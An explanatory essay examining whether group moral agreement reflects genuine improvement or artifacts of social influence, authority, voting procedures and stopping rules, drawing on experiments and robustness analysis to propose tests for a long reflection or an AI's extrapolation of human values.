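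In eight of the worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats had so far been more likely than Republicans to agree with it, in red if Republicans had been more likely to, and in purple if the two were equally likely to. Each answer could change the colour the next person saw. In the other two worlds, every statement was purple, so participants learned nothing about earlier answers. Participants could not talk to each other, and they did not know other worlds existed.

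In the worlds without influence, 51 per cent of answers matched the majority of earlier participants from the same party, about what we would expect by chance. In the worlds with influence, 62 per cent did. Agreement therefore grew within each party but not between them. The average gap between the parties' support for a statement rose from about 10 percentage points to between 21 and 29, depending on how strongly people identified with their party.

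The parties' positions varied from world to world. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For example, most Democrats accepted a statement about student character in one world and most Republicans rejected it, but in four other worlds the parties took the opposite sides. Between any two of the worlds with influence, there was a 49 per cent chance that the parties had swapped places on a given statement. Many of these changes were small, but in 20 per cent of comparisons the majority position in both parties was reversed.

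In one world, Republican majorities agreed with statements about great books, obedience and petrol engines, while Democratic majorities opposed them. Someone who saw only that world could easily have explained why a conservative would hold all three views. But the connections between opinions rarely carried over to other worlds. How strongly two opinions went together in one world explained only 3 per cent of the variation in how they went together in another.

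The first few participants had a great deal of influence, as the first draws do in Pólya's urn. Macy and colleagues compared the gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer a statement with the gap among everyone who came later in that world. The correlation was 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted the later gap less well, with a correlation of 0.18. Elsewhere in the paper, Macy and colleagues give this figure as 0.43. Since 0.18 is roughly the square of 0.43, they may have reported the squared correlation by mistake. The early answers were the better predictor on either figure, but the difference would be smaller if 0.43 is correct.

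Within each party, social influence made members agree more and made their views harder to predict from one world to the next. We should be careful about applying this to a whole civilisation, because each party in the experiment had an opposing party to define itself against. The design also made early leads hard to reverse. Participants saw only which party was ahead, so a narrow lead looked the same as a wide one. Macy and colleagues chose this display deliberately, noting that people usually know which party supports a policy without knowing exactly how popular it is.

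### Deference to an authority

An authority can influence people even when nobody else agrees with it. In his 1935 study, Sherif told twenty students at a teachers' college in Ankara that the light would move either to the right or to the left. They reported the suggested direction in 837 out of 1,000 trials. In later experiments at Harvard and Columbia, he suggested one direction to each of 17 people in the first session and the opposite direction in the second. They reported the suggested direction 87 per cent of the time in the first session but only 65 per cent in the second, because some of them kept seeing the light move in the direction he had suggested first.

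In his later study, Sherif quotes an account by an assistant in psychology at Columbia University who had some prestige with a friend, Miss X. She was estimating the movement at about five inches when the assistant began to say twelve. Miss X moved to eight, then to about twelve. When the assistant changed to three, she gradually came down too, with some resistance. Sherif then told her that she was underestimating the distance, and she immediately raised her estimates again. This is a single anecdote with no comparison case, but it illustrates how an authority can lead someone to one answer and then to a conflicting one without giving a reason for either.

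The Mormon Church's abandonment of polygamy under federal pressure is a case in which authority changed a moral view. The government could punish Mormons for having several wives, but it could not convince them that God disapproved. Wilford Woodruff, the Church's president, could do so by announcing his revelation of 1890, because Mormons regarded him as a prophet. A member who gave up polygamy on his word may have sincerely accepted that it was now wrong, whereas one who feared prison may only have complied.

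Forethought uses the case to illustrate how pressure to conform outwardly can eventually change what people believe. If the government had left the Church alone, the revelation would probably not have come in 1890, and Mormons might have gone on agreeing that polygamy was right, although the moral arguments would have been the same. Their agreement seems to have depended more on federal policy than on those arguments. We cannot be sure, because we can't observe what would have happened without federal pressure, and closer contact with other Americans might have led Mormons to give up polygamy later anyway.

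People may later find their own reasons for a value they first adopted because of force or authority, as the beaten boy could find his own reasons to be honest. Forethought also cites Germany and Japan, which embraced democratic values after their defeat in the Second World War. Many Germans today could defend democracy without mentioning the Allied armies.

### When other people have less influence

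Macy and colleagues' second experiment gives some reason for optimism. The researchers turned the survey into a game for 2,310 people, who could win $100 by correctly predicting which party would be more likely to agree with a statement in a separate poll. Participants in the worlds with influence saw the same colours as before. They then chose the most likely of three explanations for their party's position, made their prediction, and gave their own opinion.

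Macy and colleagues had expected the prize and the prediction task to strengthen social influence, but they weakened it. In the worlds with influence, 38 per cent of predictions went against the pattern set by earlier participants, and people then tended to give opinions that matched their predictions. The gap between the parties in the worlds without influence now correlated at 0.69 with the gap in the worlds with influence, compared with 0.42 for the first ten participants. Macy and colleagues think choosing an explanation drew people's attention to what might make a statement appeal to one party, and away from what others had said.

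This suggests that even thinking briefly about a claim's content can make the outcome depend less on who spoke first. It does not show that the participants were responding to good reasons, because they had thought about why a party might like a statement, not whether it was true. A position that appeals to Republicans in every world is less contingent than one that depends on the first ten answers, but it may appeal to them because of a prejudice.

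Early accidents may also wear off as more people take part. Macy and colleagues report that Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that the worlds with influence were moving towards the results of the worlds without it. They compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants in their own data and found no sign of this pattern, though they accept that the worlds might have converged if the experiment had continued indefinitely. The difference may be due to what participants were shown. In Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song moved it slightly up the chart, whereas a single dissenting answer in the political experiments usually left the displayed colour unchanged. How long an early accident lasts may therefore depend on what people can see of one another's choices.

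MacNeil and Sherif's extreme norm also faded quickly, which suggests that people will not keep accepting just any norm. But if newcomers reject norms that seem far-fetched, the accidental values most likely to survive are those that seem reasonable, which are also the hardest for a civilisation to recognise as accidents.

Following other people can be reasonable. Sherif had told his participants that the light would move, and if it had, another person's estimate would have been useful evidence of how far. Franzen and Mader describe two experiments in which people seem to have followed others because they wanted to be right. Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, after two planted participants had given wrong answers. The chance of a cash reward for accuracy made people conform less when the task was easy, but more when it was difficult. Bhanot and Williamson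 gave 391 people trivia questions and showed them the most popular answer to each. Paying them for correct answers made them more likely to choose it. Other studies found that payment reduced conformity, so the evidence is mixed. Still, someone facing a hard moral question might reasonably consult people who have thought about it longer.

A group can reach an arbitrary conclusion even when its members defer to others for good reasons. A Democrat who knows nothing about foreign tax policy may do well to follow other Democrats if some of them have studied it. In Macy and colleagues' survey, the first Democrats to answer had no special knowledge, and those who followed them could not find this out. Each follower might have acted sensibly, yet a few uninformed guesses could lead to a large majority, much as Dr Berg and a thousand colleagues could sign Dr Amin's diagnosis without examining the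 child.

A long moral reflection would differ from all these experiments, in which participants spent minutes or hours on questions that meant little to them and most could not exchange arguments. People who have thought about abortion for years will not change sides because a sentence appears in red, and Macy and colleagues do not deny that deep religious and cultural commitments influence opinions on such subjects. The experiments are more relevant to new moral questions on which few people have settled views, such as how much insects matter. But over thousands of years, later generations would have far more opportunity to notice a poor argument than survey participants had.

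A reflecting group would also face pressures that the experiments left out. Macy and colleagues think social influence would probably have been much stronger if participants had been able to talk to one another. Their study also excluded news reports, campaigns and social movements. MacNeil and Sherif say that political and religious attitudes can last for generations even when circumstances no longer suit them. They regarded their work with the light as only a start, because nobody had yet shown that the method could be extended to questions people care about.

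## How the procedure can produce the agreement

Even when the members of a group think for themselves, their result can depend on the rules of their discussion. These rules determine who takes part, how the group combines its members' views and when the discussion ends. A *procedural artifact* is a feature of the result that would change under different but equally defensible rules.

### Combining people's views

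A town inherits a plot of land and could use it for a hospital, a school or a nature reserve. A third of the residents put the hospital first, the school second and the reserve last. Another third prefer the school, then the reserve, then the hospital. The rest prefer the reserve, then the hospital, then the school. So two thirds prefer the hospital to the school, two thirds prefer the school to the reserve, and two thirds prefer the reserve to the hospital. Condorcet showed that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even though each person's own preferences are consistent.

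Suppose the town votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or school | Hospital | Hospital or reserve | Reserve |
| School or reserve | School | School or hospital | Hospital |
| Reserve or hospital | Reserve | Reserve or school | School |

The residents' preferences are the same in all three rows, but whichever option the town leaves out of the first vote wins. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore choose the result, and if the town draws lots for the agenda, the result depends on chance.

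List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, point out that Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, extends such problems well beyond majority rule. It is less clear how often they arise. If three people each ranked three options at random, their votes would form a cycle one time in 18, and the chance rises with more people or more options. But people do not rank things at random, and several researchers cited in the paper argue that cycles are rare in practice.

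A group can also get one result by voting on its reasons and the opposite result by voting on its conclusion. Say Ruth, Omar and Pia, the trustees of the charitable fund, are deciding whether to pay for a campaign against shrimp farming. They agree that they should pay if shrimp can suffer and such suffering would matter more than the farmers' livelihoods, and not otherwise.

| | Can shrimp suffer? | Would it matter more than livelihoods? | Pay for the campaign? |
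|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Pia | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the trustees vote on the first two questions and draw the conclusion that follows, they pay for the campaign. If they vote on the campaign directly, they refuse. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Voting on the reasons lets the trustees give donors a consistent explanation of their decision, while voting on the campaign gives a decision that most trustees think is right. Since there is a good case for either method, the decision depends on which one they happen to use.

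The town and the trustees each end with a group verdict, but nobody has come to agree with anyone else. If the trustees pay for the campaign, two of the three still think they shouldn't have. But the minutes will record that the board resolved to oppose shrimp farming, and Omar may defend the decision in public because he thinks trustees should stand together. Someone who joins the board twenty years later could reasonably assume that all its founders held this view. In a reflection lasting thousands of years, most people would know the earlier stages only from records like these.

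The town's residents might also agree beforehand to accept the result of the vote. They would then agree on how to choose, which is often sufficient for living together, but not on whether a reserve is better than a hospital.

### Groups that settle on the middle

People who look for an answer they can all accept can reach agreement through discussion, and the make-up of the group can determine what they agree on. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with the audiences of two public events, analysing answers from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. Participants considered cases such as a couple ending a pregnancy at 20 weeks, and parents smothering their crying baby so that soldiers would not find and kill the whole family. They rated how acceptable each action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident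 they were. They then discussed each case in groups of three for up to two minutes, and wrote down a number that all three accepted or an X if they could not find one.

Groups whose ratings were far apart reached consensus less often. Those that did often had extreme members who were unsure of their ratings and a moderate member who was sure of hers, whom Navajas and colleagues call a "confident gray". The middle member's rating had more weight in the group's agreed rating than either of the others, and its weight grew with her confidence. Neither a simple average of the three ratings nor an average weighted by confidence could account for this.

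Who counts as the middle member depends on the other two. Navajas and colleagues give the example of a group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10. The average is 6.3, but the middle member is at 9, so if the others follow her, the group ends up more extreme than it began. If someone with a rating of 5 had sat in her place, following the middle member would have led the same two people to 5. The mix of opinions within the groups was about what random seating would have produced, so the rating a person was led to depended largely on where she sat.

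The discussions changed some people's private opinions too. In Buenos Aires, participants rated the cases again on their own after the discussions. Those with extreme ratings changed them 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent among 98 students who rated the same cases twice without discussing them. People also became more confident after talking, especially if their group had reached consensus.

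Navajas and colleagues think the middle members acted as mediators, explaining each side to the other. In groups that reached consensus, but not in those that failed, one extreme member's first rating helped to predict the other's final rating. The experiment measured people's ratings but not what they said, and it did not assign confident moderates to groups at random. In two minutes, a moderate may have helped two opponents understand each other, or may just have suggested the easiest number to settle on. The scale also allowed a compromise, since people can agree on a 5 but have no middle option when they must answer yes or no.

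A view is not better because it falls between two others. In a debate between slaveholders and abolitionists, a confident moderate might have proposed keeping slavery but having owners treat their slaves more kindly.

### Judging together and judging alone

People may also accept something as a group that they would not accept alone. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, studied this with moral dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist in Germany finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder. Publishing it would wreck a trade agreement that will create 10,000 jobs, so he ignores the evidence. Judging his choice acceptable is the more utilitarian answer because it puts the total benefit ahead of the rule.

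The first experiment had 73 participants in 16 groups of four or five. They rated 16 dilemmas alone, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of the dilemmas for three minutes each and agreed on ratings, after which everyone rated all 16 alone again. In *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, the doctoral thesis that includes the study, Keshmirian (2021) sets out three ways the presence of others might affect people's judgments, each with a different prediction.

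| Possible effect of the group | Group's rating, compared with private ones | Private ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| People want to look principled in front of others | Less utilitarian | No change |
| Discussion makes people reason more | More utilitarian | More utilitarian |
| Company eases the stress of breaking a moral rule | More utilitarian | No change |

The groups gave more utilitarian ratings than their members did alone, whether before or after the discussion. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.4 times as great when people judged together. Their private judgments did not change, so they had agreed to something that many of them did not personally accept. This fits the stress explanation. In a second, online experiment, groups were again more utilitarian, and people were less anxious during and after the discussion than before it. But if they were still calmer afterwards,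 it is not obvious why their private judgments did not stay more utilitarian.

A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, suggests a different explanation. It used a statistical model to separate how much people cared about consequences, how much they cared about moral norms and how reluctant they were to act at all. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but they cared about norms just as much and were no more willing to act. The experiments can't settle whether this shift is an improvement, as a utilitarian could say because she thinks consequences are what matter, or a distortion, as someone who thinks the journalist had a duty to publish will say.

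In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Two or three copies of the same model discussed dilemmas for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. All six models became more willing to accept directly harming one person to help others, though one did so clearly only in groups of three. The reasons seemed to differ from those in human groups. Some models became less sensitive to moral norms, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Since the members of each group were copies, the shift could not have come from combining different convictions. If a machine simulated people's discussions to find out what they would value, its answer might therefore depend on the fact that it had simulated a discussion.

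Anyone who organises a long reflection has to decide when to record what people think. Keshmirian would have recorded one answer if she had asked her participants only before they left the group, and a different one if she had asked them only in private afterwards. It would be hard to say that either was the right time to ask.

### When the discussion stops

Some groups, such as many juries, have to keep talking until everyone agrees. If a group with this rule ever finishes, it finishes in agreement, whatever the subject. Suppose three people are each independently for or against a proposal each day, with even chances, and stop on the first day they all agree. The chance that they agree on any given day is 1/4, so they have a 94 per cent chance of finishing within ten days. They are equally likely to finish for the proposal or against it.

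The same rule can help a group choose the better side if its members respond to reasons. If each member has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the better side on any given day, they will agree on that side 77 per cent of the time. But a prejudice that makes each member 60 per cent likely to favour the worse side will lead them to agree on that side just as often. In a real group, the result may also depend on who is most willing to stay late.

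Groups can also become unanimous because people leave. Suppose half of a community gives the interests of future people a weight of 2 out of 10 and the other half gives them 8. They quarrel, and each half founds its own settlement. An observer who visits only one settlement will find complete agreement on a hard question, although nobody has changed their mind. Dissent might also disappear without anyone moving away, if dissenters stop coming to meetings or fail to pass on their views to their children.

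In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, describes a less visible way to stop too soon. A person seeking reflective equilibrium stops when her moral views are consistent and she no longer wants to change them. She therefore judges whether she has finished only by the views she ends up with. She hopes that decent starting values will lead to decent final ones, but nothing in the definition of the end point requires this. Armstrong says that an extrapolated volition that had gone badly wrong would likewise be coherent and include no wish for further extrapolation.

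Armstrong thinks mistakes along the way make this more likely. He imagines someone who values both the preservation of human cultures and individual freedom. These conflict when, for example, a culture survives only because its young people cannot leave. Working out how much of each to give up is difficult, but the difficulty disappears if she drops one of them at any point. She then has no reason to go back, because she no longer holds the value that would have made her object.

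Even a small chance of dropping a value for a bad reason adds up over time. Suppose a civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance each decade of permanently dropping one of two conflicting values for such a reason. Over the 10,000 years that MacAskill suggested, it has a 63 per cent chance of dropping one. If it could just as easily have dropped the other, the value that survives is arbitrary, yet people may agree more than they did when they held both.

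A reader of Armstrong's post proposed requiring that values not become simpler as they become more consistent, and Armstrong had suggested a similar safeguard himself. This would stop someone from dropping freedom as a value just to remove a conflict. But another reader objected that a society with different moral rules for each race makes its morality simpler when it adopts the same rules for everyone. Under the safeguard, that change would count as a loss. We have to look at the reasons for a simplification to tell whether it is good or bad.

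### Choices in extrapolating people's wishes

In coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would predict what people would agree on after idealisation. Whoever designs the prediction procedure must decide whose wishes to include, how and in what order to improve them, and what to do about the conflicts that remain. Some of these choices are much easier to defend than others.

Yudkowsky had good reasons for including all of humanity, but the designer still has to set a cut-off date for the people the AI counts. Any date is arbitrary, because a baby born an hour after it has as good a claim to be included as one born an hour before. One baby among billions will rarely affect the result, whereas including chickens could change it a great deal. There are serious arguments for and against including them, so the designer need not choose arbitrarily, though this is one of the moral questions that people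 might have hoped the extrapolation would answer. If she decides it beforehand, the result will partly reflect her own judgment.

Correcting people's factual mistakes is easy to defend, as when Fred learns which box the diamond is in, but it is harder to say what else would make someone a better judge. Keshmirian's thesis reports that an anti-anxiety drug made healthy people's judgments more utilitarian in one experiment, while a drug that raises serotonin made them less utilitarian in another. Designers might therefore push humanity's values in opposite directions, depending on whether they thought wiser people would be calmer or more troubled by harming others. They would also have to decide how much wiser to make people, and there is no standard way to make a person twice as wise.

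The order of the improvements may matter as well. Suppose Fred hates Steve but hopes one day to hate nobody, and does not know that Steve has done something shameful. If the AI first imagines Fred without his hatred and then imagines him learning what Steve did, Fred may be sad for Steve. If he learns it first, he may decide that his hatred was justified and stop wishing to be rid of it. One designer could argue that people should calm down before they hear bad news, and another that Fred should know what he is forgiving. Both arguments are reasonable, and Fred's considered view of Steve may depend on which designer builds the AI.

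When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, Yudkowsky would let a strong minority block a weak majority, so the AI needs some way to compare how strongly different people want things. It also has to decide what to ask them. The trustees would support the campaign if the AI asked about their reasons and oppose it if the AI asked about the campaign, and humanity might be divided in the same way. Leaving a matter open when wishes conflict is a sensible precaution if the alternative is irreversible, but it also favours whatever arrangement people happen to have at the time.

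The AI may also try a different order of evaluation if the first yields no coherent answer, much as a group might keep talking until it agrees. If each order independently has a 10 per cent chance of yielding a coherent answer, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of finding one within 22 attempts. Other orders could have yielded different answers that were just as coherent, so the designer might read too much into the coherence of the one it found. Comparing the answers from many orders would be safer than accepting the first coherent one.

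### Whether a good procedure can improve judgment

Someone could reply that this only shows how much the choice of procedure matters. A court that hears both sides is better than one that hears only the prosecution, and we can explain why without knowing whether the defendant is guilty. A group that adopted procedures like this might get better results, and List and colleagues have some evidence that discussion can remove one of the faults above.

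In the town that voted on its land, the order of votes mattered because the residents had no common way of seeing the choice. Suppose that after some discussion they all see the options as a range from most building to least, with the hospital at one end, the reserve at the other and the school, with its playing fields, in between. The residents who like the reserve best now put the school second and the hospital last. Each option is still the first choice of a third of the town, but the school now beats each of the others by two to one, so it wins whatever the order of the votes.

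Preferences like these are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be placed along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With three options, nobody ranks the middle one last. The town's original preferences did not fit on any line, because each option was the last choice of a third of the residents. When everyone's preferences fit on one line, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and the favourite of the person in the middle wins. List calls agreement on what the line represents *meta-agreement*, as opposed to agreement on which option to choose.

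List and colleagues looked for this change in nine Deliberative Polls, which covered thirteen issues, including how Texas should meet its demand for electricity, whether Australia should become a republic and what to do with the airport in New Haven. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefing papers and then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts. Trained moderators make sure that everyone takes part, and do not push the groups towards or away from consensus. Afterwards, the participants answer the same questions again.

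The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose preferences fitted on a single line. On average it rose by 10 percentage points. It rose by 13 points on the ten issues that had received less public attention beforehand, and hardly changed on the other three. It rose by 15 points among participants who did well on factual questions at the end, but by only 5 among those who did badly. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people were learning about the issue, not just copying the opinions of politicians they liked. The comparison is suggestive, but people who do well on such questions may also differ in other ways.

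Agreement about which option was best increased on only four of the thirteen issues, and on average it fell slightly. It tended to fall more where preferences came to fit a line better. As List and colleagues put it, the more people disagreed, "the more they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about." So discussion made results less likely to depend on the order of the votes, without making people agree. This counts against using agreement to measure how arbitrary a group's values are, because one kind of arbitrariness fell while disagreement grew.

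The finding is too narrow to support the reply. It concerns cycles, and provides little evidence about whether people discarded a value too soon or gave a confident moderate too much weight. On eight of the thirteen issues, the weekends changed which option could beat all the others, but the study could not tell whether the new winners were better. It also did not show that participants chose the right line along which to order the options. List and colleagues suggest that people might come to see coal, gas and wind power as running from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. That line leaves out the people who live next to the power station. If the briefing papers had begun with them, the participants might have had an equally orderly discussion along a different line, with a different option in the middle.

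## Tests that could separate improvement from mere consensus

Nobody has a list of right moral answers to check a group's conclusion against, but we can sometimes test whether the conclusion depends on things that should not matter. A conclusion is *robust* if it stays the same when irrelevant features of the group's reflection change, and *robustness analysis* means deliberately changing those features to see whether it does. Scientists use it when they suspect that a result comes from their equipment or assumptions rather than from the thing they are studying.

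### Robustness analysis in science

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach describes how the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water in 1827. Brown ruled out currents and evaporation as the cause. The grains were unusually large and cylindrical, so he tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. To test whether living matter contained some force of its own, he ground up minerals, and the powder moved too. Later scientists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting and still saw the motion. In 1905 Albert Einstein attributed it to the movement of the liquid's molecules, and the physicist Jean Perrin argued that the experiments had ruled out both the particles and anything outside the liquid as the source.

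In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins recommended a similar method for theoretical models. Every model of predators and prey contains false assumptions, such as that prey never hide or that predators never get full. Levins thought that if models with different false assumptions but the same basic account of predation give the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one of those assumptions. He wrote, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Biologists have used the method to support the Volterra principle, which says that, other things being equal, a poison that kills both predators and prey will leave more prey and fewer predators.

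Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described such methods as ways to "triangulate" on a phenomenon. Schupbach reports Wimsatt's argument that if each of three methods has a 10 per cent chance of misleading us, and they go wrong independently, the chance that all three mislead us is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The argument fails if one fault can affect all three. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, note that Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people assume without good evidence that their methods are independent.

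Scientists also learn when a result fails the test. In early electron-microscope pictures of bacteria, biologists saw a bag-shaped structure they named the mesosome. It appeared only when they prepared the sample in certain ways, so they concluded that the preparation had created it. We should be equally suspicious of a moral conclusion that a group reaches under one voting rule but not others.

### Whether flawed models can support one another

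Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models may agree because of something they have in common rather than because of anything in the world. Houkes and colleagues illustrate the problem with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups of people start at random places on a checkerboard and move according to who their neighbours are. Even if each person wants only a third of her neighbours to belong to her own group, the board ends up divided into separate neighbourhoods. Suppose some further result holds in every version of the model, however far people can see across the board. We can conclude that it holds in a real city only if we have reason to think that one of these versions describes the city correctly. If people there move mainly because of rents, the agreement among the versions is not evidence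 that the result holds in that city.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, summed up their argument as three cases. If we know that at least one of several models is true, whatever they all imply is true. If we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) gives an example that resembles the favourable case. A detective knows that exactly one of the people in a room saw a murder, but not which one. The others can only guess or lie. If they all name the same suspect, and the detective has no reason to suspect collusion, he can be fairly confident that they are right, although most of them are right by luck. Similarly, if we knew that at least one of ten groups would reflect well, we could trust a conclusion that all ten reached without knowing which group had reflected well.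 But we don't know this about any set of human groups, since they might all have the same bias.

Levins replied that a model is usually partly true and partly false. It has a core, which biologists either believe or want to test, and variable parts, which they add for convenience. If the core gives the same result with every admissible set of variable parts, the result follows from the core alone, and biologists can use observation to decide whether the core is right.

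Suppose a group's reflection is repeated with accidents such as the speaking order varied each time. If every run reaches the same conclusion, we may infer that it comes from what the runs have in common. But that includes any bias that all the members have, as well as the reasons they considered. The group can't check its assumptions about what counts as a good reason in the way that biologists can check an assumption about predators by watching them.

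### Ruling out one rival at a time

Brown's experiments were not independent in Wimsatt's sense. They used much the same set-up, so learning that one had misled him should have made him trust the others less. Schupbach concludes that a new test helps if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier tests did not, and that independence is not what makes it useful. Pollen from other plants could show that the first plant's odd grains were not responsible, but Brown needed minerals to rule out a force in living matter. The new test may be almost identical to the last one, as long as the favoured explanation leads us to expect the same result again and the rival leads us to expect a different one.

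Schupbach uses probability theory to calculate how much such a test should raise our confidence. Suppose the members of a club agree, after a year of discussion, that insects matter morally. We assign a probability of 0.3 to their having been persuaded by good reasons, 0.5 to their having followed the first speaker, and 0.2 to something else. A second club of similar people begins with a speaker who rejects the view, but its members come to accept it. If following the first speaker would have led them to reject it, we can discard that explanation and divide its probability between the other two. If both of those would have made the second result certain, the probability of good reasons rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6.

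In Schupbach's analysis, a test supports an explanation more strongly if it eliminates a rival that was plausible and fitted the earlier results well. But the other surviving explanations gain too. The probability of "something else", which may include a prejudice that both clubs share, has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. If we had thought "something else" was only half as likely as good reasons to produce the view a second time, the probability of good reasons would have risen to 0.75. So how far we should trust a conclusion that has passed a test depends partly on explanations the test did not address.

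### Eight tests for a reflecting group

The table lists eight tests, each with a rival explanation it could rule out and something else that might still explain the agreement if the group passed.

| Test | Rival explanation | Result we would expect if the rival were correct | What might still explain the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated reruns | Chance events during the discussion | Each group agrees, but different groups reach different views | A bias or rule common to all the groups |
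| Changed order of arguments | The influence of whatever people heard first | The conclusion changes with the order | An argument missing from every version |
| Different procedure | The agenda, voting method or stopping rule | The conclusion changes with the rules | A bias that has the same effect under any rules |
| Different starting population | A culture, interest or temperament that the members had in common | People without it reach another view | Biases that both populations have |
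| Private retesting | Reluctance to disagree in public | Members give other answers when alone | Conformity that has become sincere belief |
| Telling members what caused their view | An influence they had not noticed | Many of them give up the view | Attachment to the view, or excuses they found later |
| Informed dissenters | Objections that nobody happened to raise | Members change their minds when they hear them | Objections that nobody has thought of |
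| A planted bad view | Readiness to accept whatever someone proposes | The group accepts the planted view | Errors that the testers also make |

Isolated reruns need similar people, the same materials and no contact between the groups, as in the parallel worlds of Macy and colleagues. They also need enough groups to show whether the outcome varies by chance. If each group is equally likely to reach either of two views, three groups will all agree a quarter of the time, while ten will all agree only once in 512 attempts on average. Rare outcomes are harder to detect. If only 10 per cent of groups reach the other view, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of the ten will.

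Researchers could test whether the order of the arguments changes what a group agrees on. Ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so researchers would have to choose some at random. They should also keep everything else the same. If a second group hears the arguments in a new order, votes by a new method, and disagrees with the first group, researchers can't tell which change was responsible.

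People should choose a new starting population to test a particular suspicion. If they suspect that landowners oppose votes for labourers out of self-interest, they should recruit labourers rather than landowners from another county.

Asking members privately can reveal that they agreed only in public, but it may not separate improvement from consensus, since Sherif's participants kept to a planted norm even when they judged the light's movement alone. It might help to wait several months and then ask members about cases the group never discussed. Someone who accepts that pain matters in any creature should be able to say what follows for lobsters. Someone who has only picked up the group's verdict on pigs may not know what to say, or may answer as she would have before she joined.

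Telling members what influenced them resembles the email about subliminal cues in Vavova's example. Researchers might reveal that they had drawn lots to decide which groups would hear a famous advocate of the view. If many members then reconsider the arguments and give up the view, the advocate's fame was probably sustaining it. If nobody does, the members may have good reasons, or they may just dislike admitting that someone influenced them. Some people might abandon a sound view out of embarrassment. To allow for this, the researchers could tell other members about an influence known to have had no effect and count how many give up the view.

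Dissenters can test an agreement only if they know the group's arguments well and can speak without fear. A clever opponent may win people over to a worse view, so if the group changes its mind, that shows the agreement was fragile, not that it was mistaken. If the dissenters come to agree with the group, researchers should ask them again in private, because they may have hidden their doubts when outnumbered.

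One test is to have someone argue for a conclusion that the testers know to be wrong and see whether the group rejects it. Airports test their security staff similarly by sending people through with fake bombs. The planted view should be fairly plausible, because MacNeil and Sherif's participants soon abandoned an extreme norm but kept much of a moderate one for generations of participants.

The testers should also plant some good views that the group will find unfamiliar, because a group can reject bad views by resisting anything new. Suppose a group accepts 80 per cent of the good views and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Its acceptance of a new view is useful evidence that the view is good, with a likelihood ratio of 8. A group that accepts only 10 per cent of either kind rejects bad views just as reliably, but its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so is no evidence either way.

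These ratios apply to new views only if new mistakes are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, and testers can plant only mistakes they recognise. Locke, who opposed tolerating atheists, might have planted the view that they deserve toleration and counted the group's rejection of it as a success.

### Three groups and ten options

Three isolated groups each choose one of ten ways to spend a charitable fund. If every group picks at random, there are ten options on which they could all agree, and the probability that they all pick a particular one is 0.1³. The probability of agreement is therefore 10 × 0.001, or 1 per cent. Now suppose that one option is best and that each group independently has a 0.8 probability of finding it. They will all find it with probability 0.8³, about 51 per cent. (They could also all make the same mistake, but if their mistakes are spread evenly over the other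 nine options, this adds only about 0.01 percentage points.)

A shared bias could produce the same figure. If each group has a 0.8 probability of choosing the same wrong option, perhaps because it flatters the donors, all three will agree on it about 51 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Probability that all three groups agree | Its probability before we see the choices | Its probability after they agree |
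|---|---|---|---|
| Each group picks at random | 1% | 1/3 | 1% |
| Each group tends to find the best option | 51% | 1/3 | 49.5% |
| A shared bias draws each group to one wrong option | 51% | 1/3 | 49.5% |

The agreement almost rules out random choice, but it leaves us exactly as unsure as before whether the groups are wise or biased. Adding more groups that might share the same bias would not help, because each would be as likely to choose the option if it were biased as if it were wise.

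A choice by a fourth group without the bias could help show whether the first three groups agreed because they found the best option or because they shared a bias. If they found the best option, the fourth group has a 0.8 probability of choosing it too. If they were biased, and an unbiased group would choose at random, the probability that the fourth group makes the same choice is 0.1. Starting from even odds, the same choice would raise the odds that the option is the best to 8 to 1, while a different choice would make the odds 4.5 to 1 in favour of bias.

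We also have to be confident that the fourth group lacks the bias. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the group has it. If bias explains the first three choices, the probability that the fourth group makes the same one is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.45. Its agreement raises the odds only to 0.8/0.45, or about 1.8 to 1, so the test has lost most of its value.

A single disagreement is not decisive either. If three groups each find the best option 80 per cent of the time, they will fail to agree unanimously in almost half of all trials. At least two of the three will find it about 90 per cent of the time, so it is more sensible to look for a majority than for unanimity.

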